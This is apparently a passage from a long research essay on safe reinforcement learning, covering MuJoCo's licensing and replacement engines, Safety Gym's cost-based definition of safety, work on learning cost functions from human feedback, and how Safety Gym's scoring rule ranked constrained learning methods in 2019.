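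MuJoCo's restriction on containers was separate from its price. A container, usually made with Docker, bundles a program with the other software it needs so that it runs the same way on any computer. Körber and colleagues wanted to test every simulator on a server, a workstation and a notebook, and containers were the obvious way to do it. They had MuJoCo but could not get the academic licence that would have allowed them to put it in a container, possibly because they worked at the German Aerospace Center and an applied research centre in Hamburg, not at a university. Instead, they ran MuJoCo outside a container. This probably made little difference to their results, since earlier studies had found that Docker hardly slows a program down.

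The obstacle to running MuJoCo in containers was legal, not technical. Shadow Robot Company, which makes robotic hands, distributed a container with a MuJoCo simulation inside and told users to add their own licence key. But the legal restriction would have made large experiments more awkward for a researcher with the wrong licence, because containers are a common way to run many copies of a program on a shared cluster.

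### How a paid engine became part of a free standard

OpenAI released Gym for free, and Gym's interface worked with any physics engine, but its simulated robots ran on MuJoCo. OpenAI could not include a proprietary program in the installation, so users had to get MuJoCo and a licence key themselves. They could still use Gym's Atari games and simple problems, such as balancing a pole, without paying for MuJoCo.

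OpenAI seems to have chosen the engine that it used itself. *Faster physics in Python* (2017) describes mujoco-py, OpenAI's Python wrapper for MuJoCo, as one of the company's core tools for robotics research and says that OpenAI developed the new version over the previous year. So the choice followed a preference that control researchers already had. Once MuJoCo was part of Gym, it also reached people who had never compared physics engines. A researcher with a new learning method had to show that it beat older methods, which had been scored on Gym's robots.

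In *robo-gym*, Lucchi, Zindler and colleagues (2020) compared seven software packages for training robots by RL, including their own. Three used MuJoCo: the robotics tasks in Gym, DeepMind's Control Suite and SURREAL. To measure popularity, they counted how many times other programmers had made their own copy of each package's code. The three MuJoCo packages had 5,951 copies in total, and the three rivals for which they had figures had 114. This exaggerates MuJoCo's share, because 5,600 of those copies were of Gym as a whole, and many of the people who made them probably never used its robotics tasks. But the Control Suite alone had 291 copies, more than twice as many as the three rivals combined.

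MuJoCo did not dominate robotics in the same way. Lucchi and colleagues saw no clear preference for one engine among roboticists, who often used Gazebo or CoppeliaSim because these worked with their other tools. In *RL STaR Platform*, Blum, Paillet and colleagues (2020) explain the difference partly by noting that many machine-learning researchers came from outside robotics and overlooked its traditional simulators, which were also slow for learning. This suggests that a laboratory's choice of engine depended on its research community as well as its budget.

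### Roboschool and PyBullet

Many Gym users complained to OpenAI about having to buy a licence for the MuJoCo tasks. The company responded in 2017 with Roboschool, twelve environments built on the open-source Bullet engine. It said Roboschool would let everyone do research "regardless of their budget". Eight of the twelve environments were new versions of Gym's MuJoCo tasks.

OpenAI changed the robots in Roboschool, its free version of the MuJoCo tasks, to make them move more realistically. It made the four-legged Ant heavier, so that it usually kept at least two feet on the ground, and retuned the two-legged Walker to move more slowly. It also changed the penalty for the Humanoid's use of energy. The changes were sensible, but they meant that a score on Roboschool's Ant could not be compared with a published score on MuJoCo's Ant. Researchers who used Roboschool had to rerun the older methods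 themselves or do without the comparison.

OpenAI also added tasks that Gym had lacked. In the old walking tasks, the robot only had to move forward, so it learned one repetitive gait and tended to fall over if pushed. In one of the new tasks, a humanoid had to run towards a flag that kept moving. In a harder version, cubes bombarded the humanoid, and it had to get up after a fall. The problem changed along with the engine in this case, but OpenAI could have written the new tasks for MuJoCo instead of Bullet.

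Others tried different engines. In one project that OpenAI mentions, researchers replaced MuJoCo in a copy of Gym with the open-source engine DART and showed that policies could transfer from one engine to the other.

Blum and colleagues report that by 2020 OpenAI had discontinued Roboschool, giving PyBullet's success as a reason. PyBullet uses the same Bullet engine, so users still had free physics. The move probably helped them, because Blum and colleagues found it hard to change Roboschool's world or add objects to it. PyBullet had a large community and good documentation, and it could load robots from several file formats, including MuJoCo's own. Users could therefore take a robot designed for MuJoCo and simulate it for free, although it might move somewhat differently.

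OpenAI built Safety Gym on MuJoCo in November 2019, even though it had known about the complaints for at least two years and had written a free alternative itself. It therefore did not choose MuJoCo for lack of a free engine.

### Papers that changed engine

Some researchers said in their papers that they had avoided MuJoCo because of its licence. *Model-Augmented Q-Learning* (Oh, Shin and colleagues, 2021) proposed a form of Q-learning in which the network learns to predict the next state and the immediate reward, as well as how much reward each action will eventually bring. The researchers noted that most RL papers tested their methods on MuJoCo, but that the engine was commercial and so not freely available to everyone. They instead used PyBullet versions of three of the standard MuJoCo robots, along with some other free tasks.

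The authors worked at Samsung's research institute and at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, and Samsung could presumably have afforded the $3,000. They objected that other people might not have access to MuJoCo, so they chose an open tool on principle. The licence affected which simulator they used, but not their question about Q-learning or the kind of robot they tested it on.

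Researchers who study robot arms went to more trouble to keep their tasks. OpenAI had published a set of MuJoCo tasks in which a robot arm pushes, slides or picks up objects. *panda-gym* (2021) recreated all of them in PyBullet with a different arm, and added a harder task in which the arm stacks two objects. Another PyBullet package from 2021, listed in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, kept the original observations, actions, goals and rewards. It appears to come from the Cardiff group that complained about the price. If so, the researchers with the most specific complaint about the fee spent time rebuilding the same problem on a free engine rather than changing subject.

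Lucchi and colleagues, at the Austrian institute Joanneum Research, objected to MuJoCo's "prohibitive licence costs" and argued that such costs can keep researchers out of the field. They chose Gazebo for robo-gym partly because of the fee, but they also complained that MuJoCo did not work well with the tools roboticists use. They wanted to train a policy in simulation and then run it on a real industrial robot, and Gazebo let them use similar controls for both, so they might well have chosen it even if MuJoCo had been free.

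One of their two tasks resembled the problems that safe RL studies. A wheeled robot had to cross a six-by-eight-metre area to a target without touching any of three half-metre cubes. It received a reward for getting closer, a large bonus for arriving and a large penalty for a collision. After training in simulation, it reached the target in 93 of 100 simulated runs and hit something in 3. On the real robot, without further training, it succeeded in 95 of 100 runs and collided in the other 5.

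This task is much like that of the wheeled robot in Safety Gym, and Lucchi and colleagues arrived at it without Safety Gym or MuJoCo. Getting a mobile robot past obstacles is an obvious problem for roboticists. They treated safety differently, penalising collisions in the reward instead of setting a separate limit on cost, but that difference has no obvious connection with the physics engine, since a programmer can write either rule in Gazebo or MuJoCo.

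In 2022 Sven Gronauer of the Technical University of Munich published a description of Bullet-Safety-Gym, a safety suite that runs on the free Bullet engine through PyBullet. Its robots include a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged walker. They have to circle, run, gather objects or reach a goal, and they incur a separate cost for unsafe events such as collisions. MuJoCo was already free by then, so its fee alone does not explain why he published the suite, though he may have started the work earlier. The suite shows that cost limits did not depend on MuJoCo. Gronauer could have built any safety problem on Bullet, but he chose constrained tasks similar to those in Safety Gym.

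### DeepMind buys MuJoCo and gives it away

On 18 October 2021 Tassa and colleagues announced that DeepMind had acquired MuJoCo and that anyone could download and use it for free. At first they released only the compiled program while they prepared the source code, which they published in full on 23 May 2022. DeepMind already employed two of MuJoCo's three original authors, Yuval Tassa and Tom Erez, who had presented the engine with Todorov in 2012 and helped announce the purchase. The Robot Report noted that customers who had paid for licences would continue to receive support.

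DeepMind said it wanted to support research everywhere. Tassa and colleagues cited an article in the journal *PNAS* that called for better open-source simulators, and TechTalks quotes the article's recommendation of "four or five simulation tools" that anyone could use. In 2022, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool gave a more practical argument. Users of commercial simulators usually can't see or change how the program works. Open-source simulators from universities avoid this problem, but they often have few users, and their maintenance suffers when the students responsible for it graduate. A company that published its code could offer both openness and steady maintenance.

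DeepMind also had its own interests. Its robotics team already relied on MuJoCo, so owning the engine removed any risk that someone else would change the terms, and outside programmers could now help improve it. TechTalks suggests that the purchase might also help DeepMind find future employees and perhaps develop products for its parent company, Alphabet, and the announcement did mention that the team was hiring. DeepMind's stated reasons may still be true, and researchers got the engine for free whatever its motives were.

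DeepMind publishes MuJoCo and its Python bindings, which have since replaced mujoco-py, under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the code, including in commercial products. DeepMind still held the copyright in 2026, and it decides what goes into the official version. It could stop working on MuJoCo or steer it towards its own needs, but it can't withdraw the code it has already released. A group that disliked the project's direction could start its own version from that code, which no customer of Roboti could have done.

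Some robotics researchers soon noticed MuJoCo's growing popularity. *mc-mujoco* (2022), which connects MuJoCo to software for controlling jointed robots, links the engine's popularity in robotics to the release of its source code. Lucchi and colleagues had found this kind of integration lacking two years earlier. *Towards advanced robotic manipulation* (2022) gives two reasons for choosing MuJoCo: the growth of its community since the release and the many existing Gym tasks that use it. The same paper also describes a barrier that the free licence did not remove. Teaching a simulated hand to manipulate objects took more than 380 million steps, which the paper describes as potentially "infeasible for most researchers".

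### Whether the fee kept anyone out

All the researchers who complained in these papers had found a way to carry on, partly because a group that gave up on simulated robots over the fee would have had no paper in which to say so. The complaints to OpenAI suggest that many users were unhappy, but not how many of them stopped, switched to Bullet, got a student licence or persuaded their department to pay. The published record can therefore show that the fee was a nuisance, but it can't rule out that it also excluded people.

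These papers offer little evidence that MuJoCo's fee changed which problems people studied. Oh and colleagues kept their question about Q-learning, and the robot-arm researchers rebuilt their tasks almost exactly. Lucchi and colleagues chose a problem that resembles those in Safety Gym. Stronger evidence would be a researcher who wanted to study, say, how a robot hand can handle fragile objects, needed MuJoCo's contact model, and settled for something simpler. This could easily have happened, but none of these authors describes it.

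The fee probably did more harm to comparisons between methods. Like the cancer researchers Fujimura studied, RL researchers needed results that would satisfy their audience, which was used to MuJoCo scores. A laboratory that used PyBullet could do equally good work and still have a reviewer ask how its method performed on the usual tasks. The problem was worse for Safety Gym than for the walking robots, because Roboschool and PyBullet offered free versions of the robots, while OpenAI never made a free version of its safety tasks.

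However, the licence fee overlapped with Safety Gym for less than two years, from November 2019 to October 2021. A laboratory that bought a licence only to use Safety Gym would have paid for two years at most, or $6,000 at the documented minimum price. If safe RL is still narrow in 2026, the fee can be responsible only if it set a pattern in those two years that continued after MuJoCo became free.

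A study like the one on mice could test for exclusion by counting the laboratories that first used MuJoCo after October 2021. It would need a comparison group, but research with PyBullet would be a misleading one because some PyBullet users will have switched to MuJoCo as soon as it was free. Each switch would raise MuJoCo's count and lower PyBullet's, so the gap would grow even if nobody new had entered the field. A better study would count only laboratories that had never published with either engine before, and check separately whether they worked on new topics. Even that would be difficult for safe RL, because Safety Gym was so new when the price changed that its use would probably have been growing anyway.

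## What Safety Gym defined as safety

OpenAI defined what counts as harm in Safety Gym's own code, which runs on top of the MuJoCo physics engine. So if software narrowed the field's idea of safety, Safety Gym is a more likely cause than MuJoCo or its licence.

### The formalism came before the suite

Ray and colleagues list three contributions in their 2019 paper: a proposal to "standardize constrained RL as the main formalism for safe exploration", Safety Gym itself, and test results for existing methods. OpenAI explained this order in its announcement, saying that to make progress on a problem, researchers have to decide what to measure before they can design algorithms that improve the measurement.

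Ray and colleagues argued that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that constraints are a natural way to do so, but they did not promote any particular learning method. Achiam had already worked on constrained methods as first author of the 2017 paper on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to keep every policy update within the cost limit. So the preference for constraints shaped the software, as someone who doubts that tools steer research would expect. But the team also wanted to steer others towards constraints, whether or not it succeeded, and it built a suite in which a separate cost was the default.

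### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Safety Gym has 27 ready-made environments, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and three levels of difficulty. The Point robot slides on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors and a third that rolls freely. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks.

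In the Goal task, the robot drives to a marked circle. In Button, it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push, it moves a box into a circle. When the robot succeeds, the software picks a new target and the episode continues.

Five kinds of object or area can make these tasks unsafe:

| Element | What it is | What incurs a cost | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger zone (a "hazard" in the software) | A circle on the floor with no physical substance | Entering it | All tasks, levels 1 and 2 |
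| Vase | A small block that the robot can push | Touching or moving it | Goal, level 2 |
| Pillar | A fixed barrier | Touching it | Push, level 2 |
| Wrong button | Any button except the highlighted one | Pressing it | Button, levels 1 and 2 |
| Gremlin | An object that keeps moving | Touching it | Button, levels 1 and 2 |

Safety Gym's nine level 0 environments contain nothing the robot must avoid, so researchers can check that it has learned the task. The other 18 are for constrained RL, and those at level 2 are more crowded than those at level 1. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

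Ray and colleagues say that the environments are inspired by practical robotics problems but do not simulate them exactly. Nearly everything on the list is an obstacle or a no-go area. The wrong button is a partial exception, because a robot may press it after mistaking it for the goal.

Safety Gym also let users choose what counted as unsafe, through a tool for building new environments from the same parts as the standard ones. An example in the official instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, sets up a Car robot, the Push task, four danger zones and four vases. One line of settings makes the danger zones count as unsafe. There is no such line for the vases, so hitting them doesn't count as unsafe, but a user could change that by adding one line.

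### How the cost reaches the agent

After every action, Safety Gym reports costs in a slot for extra information. It gives a separate number for each kind of unsafe element that counts, and a combined number called "cost". Users can set the combined number to be the sum of the separate ones or to show only whether any of them is above zero. The benchmark environments use the second setting. According to the notes in ALF, a software library that can load these environments, the cost is 1 if any part of it is positive. A robot that pushes a vase while standing in a danger zone therefore gets a cost of 1, not 2.

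The theory allows finer distinctions. A CMDP can have any number of cost functions, c₁ to c_k, each with a limit of its own:

J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k

A designer could use the separate costs to allow an average of 50 steps per episode in danger zones but no contact with moving objects, called gremlins. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set a single limit on the combined cost of all the requirements. Under that limit, a robot that spends less time in danger zones can hit more gremlins. The separate costs were still available to anyone who wanted to limit each one.

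Ray and colleagues also let users choose how to constrain the cost that Safety Gym supplies at each step. Besides a limit on the average cost, they mention limits on the probability of a very costly episode and on the average cost of the worst episodes, as well as a separate limit for every state.

Safety Gym also makes dangers easy to recognise. The robot senses its surroundings with a simulated version of lidar, which on a real robot measures distances with a laser. Each simulated sensor detects only one kind of object, so the robot gets one set of readings for danger zones and another for vases. By default, the software calculates these readings from its own list of objects instead of tracing the path of a beam. A real laser could not detect the danger zones, because they have no physical substance. The agent still has to learn which readings go with a cost, but it doesn't have to work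 out what kind of object it is sensing.

### One episode of the Goal task

In a typical episode at level 1, the Point robot starts on a floor with eight danger zones and one vase, according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, the documentation of the successor's version of the task. (Level 2 has ten of each.) At each step, the robot receives a reward for getting closer to the goal:

r_t = (D_last − D_now)β

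D_last and D_now are the agent's distances from the goal before and after the step, and β is a scaling factor. The agent gets a negative reward for moving away from the goal and a bonus for reaching it.

Suppose β is 1, the robot has to get 2 metres closer to reach the goal, and a danger zone lies on the straight line between them. On the direct route, the robot takes 50 steps, 12 of them inside the zone, and knocks the vase aside. A safe detour takes 70 steps. The distance rewards on either route add up to 2, the starting distance minus the final one, because the intermediate distances cancel, and both routes earn the same bonus. The direct route has a cost of 12, all from the danger zone because the vase doesn't count at this level, while the detour has a cost of 0.

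The careful robot loses only time. If every trip were like this one, the direct robot would reach 20 goals in an episode of 1,000 steps and run up a cost of 240. The careful one would reach 14 goals with no cost. The researcher ends up with a total reward and a total cost for each, and can compare learning methods without asking several questions that would be hard to avoid outside the simulator:

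- Who decides what is harmful? OpenAI's researchers have already decided, and nobody in the simulated room can object. Two people who disagree about whether the vase matters would have to change the settings.
- How grave is the harm? Clipping the edge of a danger zone and ramming a gremlin at full speed both cost 1 per step. Only duration makes a difference. A robot that sits in a danger zone for 100 steps does 100 times worse than one that hits something for a single step.
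- Can anyone undo it? The vase never breaks, the robot never suffers damage, and an unsafe event doesn't cut the episode short. The next episode starts with a new layout.
- Is the cost function right? In the benchmark it is right by definition, since a policy that keeps the cost under the limit is what "safe" means.

A cost of 0 or 1 makes requirements easier to specify, which is why Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses only such costs. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, a limit of 10 allows the robot to be unsafe for an average of 1 percent of the time. A limit of 10 on some graded measure of badness would be much harder to interpret. However, the cost stays at 0 until contact, so it gives the robot no warning as it approaches a vase.

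### The case against a fixed penalty

Ray and colleagues had several reasons for preferring constraints. One came from engineering, where people who work on the safety of complex systems already try to keep those systems away from the circumstances that lead to harm, an idea that a constraint expresses directly. They cite NASA's safety requirements as an example.

They also gave the reason behind OpenAI's self-driving car example: a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour is hard to get right. Suppose that a robot could learn one of three policies, and that the designer subtracts a penalty p from the reward for each unit of cost:

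| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score if p = 0.1 | Score if p = 0.5 | Score if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 20 | 60 | 14 | −10 | −40 |
| Careful | 15 | 20 | 13 | 5 | −5 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the robot scores highest by being reckless if the penalty is 0.1 and by not moving at all if it is 1. Any penalty between 0.125 and 0.75 leads to the careful policy, but the designer needs the rewards and costs in the table to calculate that range, and those are known only after training.

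If the designer sets a limit of 20 instead, a Lagrangian method can search for a suitable penalty during training. It works with the expression

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The agent still learns from a penalised reward. The algorithm adjusts the policy π to increase that reward, while raising the penalty λ whenever the cost is above the limit d and lowering λ, though never below zero, when the cost is under the limit.

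DeepMind researchers later ran into the same difficulty in a very different simulated world. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary RL agent as a baseline to collect apples in an arena without walls. The agent received 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point for falling off the edge. With penalties of 5 and 10, training no longer converged. They report this only in passing, for one learning method, but it is what Ray and colleagues would have predicted.

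Ray and colleagues also objected that a fixed penalty doesn't protect anyone during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. They wrote that formulating safety as constraints, and achieving exploration that satisfies them, solves both problems. This is true but slightly circular, because exploration that satisfies the constraints is what the field is trying to achieve. A CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but it doesn't provide a way for an untrained agent to find one without first trying some that aren't. A Lagrangian method usually starts with a nearly random policy and raises the penalty only after the robot has gone over the limit.

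"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, acknowledges in its conclusion that standard methods that neither store past experience nor build a model of the world have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. So its argument for constraints is strong on choosing a penalty, but on training it shows only that constraints are a convenient way to state what a better method should achieve.

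"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also considered multi-objective RL, which treats safety as one of several goals to trade off. Like constrained RL, this approach keeps safety and performance separate, but it has no standard equivalent of a limit on cost. The paper argued that reducing cost below a certain level usually makes no meaningful difference to safety, and that the limit marks this level. That is plausible for time spent near a dangerous machine, but for collisions with people the level would presumably be zero.

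### The definitions they turned down

Ray and colleagues called the definition of safety based on reversibility a good rule of thumb for some robots but irrelevant to many other problems, since it rules out good irreversible actions, such as a cooking robot boiling an egg, along with the bad ones.

This is a good argument against requiring every action to be reversible, but a weaker one for ignoring reversibility altogether. A designer could keep the CMDP and assign a higher cost to permanent damage than to repairable damage, but the benchmark environments assign the same cost to all damage.

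Other researchers had defined safety using the reward alone, requiring that the average reward never fall during training, that it stay above some minimum, or that it not vary too much between episodes. Ray and colleagues objected that these measures confuse safety with task performance. A delivery robot rewarded only for arriving on time would earn a high, steady reward even if it knocked someone over on every trip. The objection is sound whenever the reward leaves out the harm, as it does in Safety Gym. If the reward includes the harm, a limit on bad outcomes can make some sense, but the designer must again choose a penalty for the harm.

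Ray and colleagues suggested that well-designed cost functions could express a vast range of limits on behaviour. They compared this view to the reward hypothesis, the claim that a reward function can describe any goal. If they were right, constrained RL could represent most kinds of harm, but the costs supplied with Safety Gym covered far fewer.

### Does a cost function only move the problem?

Ray and colleagues report the main objection to their proposal. Many people who work on AI safety worry less about how an agent pursues its reward than about whether the reward describes what its designers want. Designers forget things, and an agent can do harm while collecting a reward that looked sensible. Constrained RL also requires a cost function, which designers can get wrong too. On this view, constraints only move the problem to the cost function. Ubisoft's researchers similarly wrote of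 their own work that a CMDP doesn't fully solve the problem of specifying behaviour, because someone still has to define the costs and limits.

Ray and colleagues replied that a cost function doesn't have to be written by hand. Researchers could already learn a reward function from people's judgements (Amodei had co-written a well-known 2017 paper on one way to do this), and they could learn a cost function with the same techniques. Ray and colleagues also conjectured that separating the "do"s from the "don't"s would help agents meet safety requirements more reliably and make those requirements easier to learn and to carry over to new tasks. For example, a cost for hitting people still applies when an agent switches to assembling a different product, even though the reward for assembling the first product is of little use.

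The Safety Gym team ran no experiments in 2019 on combining constraints with human preferences, but suggested that others use Safety Gym to try it. OpenAI's announcement listed it as one of the three open problems that interested the team most. Several groups have since worked on it.

### Learning the cost from safety labels

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, gave the agent the usual reward but hid the cost. An evaluator watches a recording of the robot, divided into segments, and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The program then has to infer which moments were unsafe.

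It does this by giving every state the label of its segment and counting how often the state turns up under each label. The estimated probability that a state s is safe is

p(s) = g(s) / (g(s) + b(s))

where g(s) and b(s) are the frequencies of the state in safe and unsafe segments. If p(s) is below one half, the state gets a cost of 1. Suppose the robot crosses a patch of open floor 40 times, 30 of them in safe segments. Then p is 0.75, and the program correctly treats the patch as safe. A harmless spot at the edge of a danger zone might turn up 10 times in safe segments and 30 times in unsafe ones, because robots that get that close usually go in. Its p is 0.25, so the program wrongly treats it as dangerous. With enough labels, all the errors are of this cautious kind. (In practice a neural network makes the estimate, since the robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice.)

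The method worked well on the Goal task. With a cost limit of 40, the Point robot averaged a reward of 24.7 and a cost of 35.1, compared with 26.2 and 34.2 for the best run of a Lagrangian method that had access to the true cost. The gap was larger on the harder Push task, where the method's reward was 2.7 and the Lagrangian method's was 6.0.

Chirra and colleagues also tested whether a learned cost transfers between robots. They learned a cost with the Point robot, leaving out readings about the robot's own body, and used it to train Doggo on the same task without new labels. On Goal, Doggo averaged a reward of 1.20 and a cost of 37, compared with 1.45 and 41 when it trained with the true cost. This supports part of Ray and colleagues' conjecture about transfer. They had predicted that a cost would still work on a different task, but this experiment changed only the robot.

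However, the evaluator was a script that looked up Safety Gymnasium's own cost function, not a person. It had to label every state in Goal and Push, because the robot touches the small obstacles so briefly that labels for longer segments give the learning program too little information. A person who gave one label a second would need about 17 minutes to label one episode of 1,000 steps. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can be expensive, that human feedback is often noisy, and that experiments with real people would be valuable.

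### Learning the cost from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two recordings is better than to judge each one separately. The standard way to learn from such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one run to another depends on the difference between their scores. For costs, it is

P(run 1 is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

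where C₁ and C₂ are the estimated total costs of the two runs. The program adjusts its estimates until they fit the choices.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out a problem with using this model in a CMDP. It ranks runs well, but a limit on the average cost depends on how large the costs are. Suppose nine runs cost 10 each and a tenth, in which the robot gets stuck among obstacles, costs 200. The average is 29, over a limit of 20. A model that estimates 40 for the bad run still ranks all ten correctly, but the estimated average is 13, so the robot appears safe.

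This happened in Li and colleagues' experiments even though the program also received labels showing whether each run was within the limit. On the Goal task, with a limit of 20, an agent that used the standard model had a true cost of 27. Li and colleagues then changed the training so that the estimated cost of an unsafe run had to exceed the limit by a margin, which stretches the high end of the scale. The true cost fell to 18.5, while the reward fell only from 24.3 to 23.4. On Button, with a limit of 40, the cost fell from 51 to 38.

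Li and colleagues also ran the method of Chirra and colleagues on the Goal task, where it earned a reward of only 5.8 and a cost of 8, far below the limit. They attribute this to the method overestimating costs when it learns from segments. It did much better in Chirra and colleagues' own test, probably because they labeled every state. Small differences in how an evaluator gives feedback can evidently make the trained robot either overly cautious or unsafe.

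Techniques for learning rewards can also learn costs, as Ray and colleagues said, but doing so is less straightforward than they suggested. A reward function is often good enough if it ranks behaviors correctly, while a cost function for a CMDP must also get the amounts right. Li and colleagues also assume that the feedback contains no errors. They define a safe run as one whose true cost is within the limit, so their experiment too depends on a cost function that someone has already written.

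### What happened with real people

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2025), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, used real human judgements for only two driving-simulator tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People compared pairs of recorded drives by how well the car did the task, and separately labelled each drive safe or unsafe. The experiment had no reward or cost, so other people judged the trained cars instead.

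When the program learned a reward and a cost from this feedback and then applied constrained RL, 63 percent of its drives were safe. Gong and colleagues' own method, which skips the cost function and trains the policy directly, reached 85 percent. It makes safe behaviour more likely and unsafe behaviour less likely, with a constraint on how well the policy fits the safety labels. Gong and colleagues argue that small errors in a learned cost add up over a long sequence of actions. That counts against the simplest form of Ray and colleagues' reply, which replaces a handwritten cost with a learned one and changes nothing else.

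But the experiment supports separating the "do"s from the "don't"s. A third program learned from one overall preference that covered both performance and safety, and 77 percent of its drives were safe, compared with 85 percent for the method that kept them separate. The evaluators watched only ten drives per method across three training runs, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance. All the programs learned from existing recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned cost would keep an agent safe while it explores.

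For their tests on Safety Gym tasks, Gong and colleagues generated the feedback by computer, using the true rewards and costs to label 10,000 pairs of short recordings. Their method stayed within the limit on seven of the ten representative tasks they report, and the version with a learned cost did so on three.

Rahtz and colleagues made the most extensive use of people, though they worked outside Safety Gym and had no cost signal separate from the reward. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the apple arena while trying not to fall off. A neural network trained on their recordings learned to predict what the agent would see after each action, so it could serve as a simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours watching clips from this simulator and drawing a curve for each clip that rated every moment from −1 (bad) to 1 (good). A second network learned to predict these curves. The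 agent then planned its moves using both networks, so it could learn about the edge without going over it.

This method led to between 3 and 20 times fewer accidents than ordinary RL, even counting the contractors' own falls. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. It learned both the task and the danger from a single reward, so a separate cost function isn't always necessary, although the arena had only one kind of danger at a time.

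Even here, Rahtz and colleagues decided what was harmful and told the contractors to draw negative values near the edge or, in another version of the task, near certain red blocks. The experiment shows that people can pass on a definition of safety to an agent without anyone writing it as code. It doesn't show what happens if the definition leaves something out, or if people disagree about it.

Safety Gym is least able to test that part of the objection. Its handwritten cost can stand in for a human evaluator at no expense, and it provides a correct answer to compare with the learned cost, which no group of real evaluators could do. Both are good reasons to use the suite for developing new methods. But when the labels come from the suite's own cost, a method can at best recover what OpenAI wrote in 2019, including the rule that the vase doesn't count toward the cost at level 1.

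## How the scoring rule ranked the methods

A cost function records unsafe events, but researchers need another rule to rank learning methods from those records. Ray and colleagues wrote one for Safety Gym and used it in 2019 to compare five methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Ray's coauthor Achiam had introduced in 2017, did surprisingly badly.

### Three measures

Before Safety Gym, some researchers judged safety by eye. They looked at learning curves and preferred the method whose cost had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state during training. Ray and colleagues settled on three numbers:

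- Final return is the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
- Final cost is the average number of unsafe steps per episode at the end of training.
- Cost rate is the total cost of the whole training run divided by the number of steps in it.

Only the cost rate measures safe exploration, since the other two measures describe the finished robot. Suppose a robot trains for ten million steps and 400,000 of them are unsafe. Its cost rate is 0.04, or 40 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. Even if the finished robot averages 20 unsafe steps per episode, which is within the limit of 25, it exceeded that limit on average during training.

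Ray and colleagues called their use of cost rate "potentially controversial". The rate counts every unsafe step, including those under the limit, because they reasoned that equal totals usually mean equal risk. But a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start, and a robot whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one.

The scoring rule ranks any method that breaks the limit below every method that keeps it, regardless of reward. Between two methods that keep the limit, one ranks higher only if it does better on either return or cost rate during training and at least as well on the other measure. If one has a higher return and the other has a lower cost rate, neither ranks higher.

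Rewards and costs vary a lot between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an ordinary RL method that ignores cost:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c(PPO) − d)

They scaled the cost rate by PPO's in the same way. A violation of 0 means that the robot stayed within the limit, and 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps, and PPO averages 225 in a crowded environment and 65 in a sparse one. A robot that averages 45 in both exceeds the limit by 20 each time, but its violation is 0.1 in the crowded environment and 0.5 in the sparse one. The same excess counts five times as much in the sparse environment because PPO, which ignores the limit, exceeds it by less there.

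### What an average lets through

If two robots each run for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, one might have 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while the other has none in 975 episodes and is unsafe at every step of the remaining 25. Both have 25,000 unsafe steps in total, an average of 25 per episode, so both pass.

Other measures would rank one robot above the other, but not always the same one. Ray and colleagues mention a type of limit that applies to the average across the worst episodes. In the worst 2.5 percent, the erratic robot averages 1,000 unsafe steps and the steady robot 25, so such a limit would count against the erratic robot. *SB-TRPO* reports the share of episodes without any unsafe step, which is 97.5 percent for the erratic robot and zero for the steady one. The overall average may be all that matters if the harm is wear on a machine, but if a single unsafe step could kill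 someone, the erratic robot is probably the better choice, though both are bad.

Real results tend to be uneven. Li and colleagues point out that a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be unsafe again soon, so the costs are concentrated in a few episodes. In *SB-TRPO*'s experiments on the harder Goal task, the Point robot averaged 18 unsafe steps per episode, well under 25. But 68 percent of its episodes had no unsafe steps, so the rest averaged about 56.

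### The results of 2019

Ray and colleagues tested PPO and a similar method, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), without a cost limit. They also tested Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO, all with a cost limit of 25. They trained for ten million steps, or a hundred million for Doggo, the four-legged robot, and used three seeds per environment. They chose the settings for each method by hand and warned that the results might not show any method at its best.

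These are the normalised averages for all 18 constrained environments, and for the six that use Doggo:

| Method | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Return, Doggo only | Violation, Doggo only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | 0.688 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
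| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |

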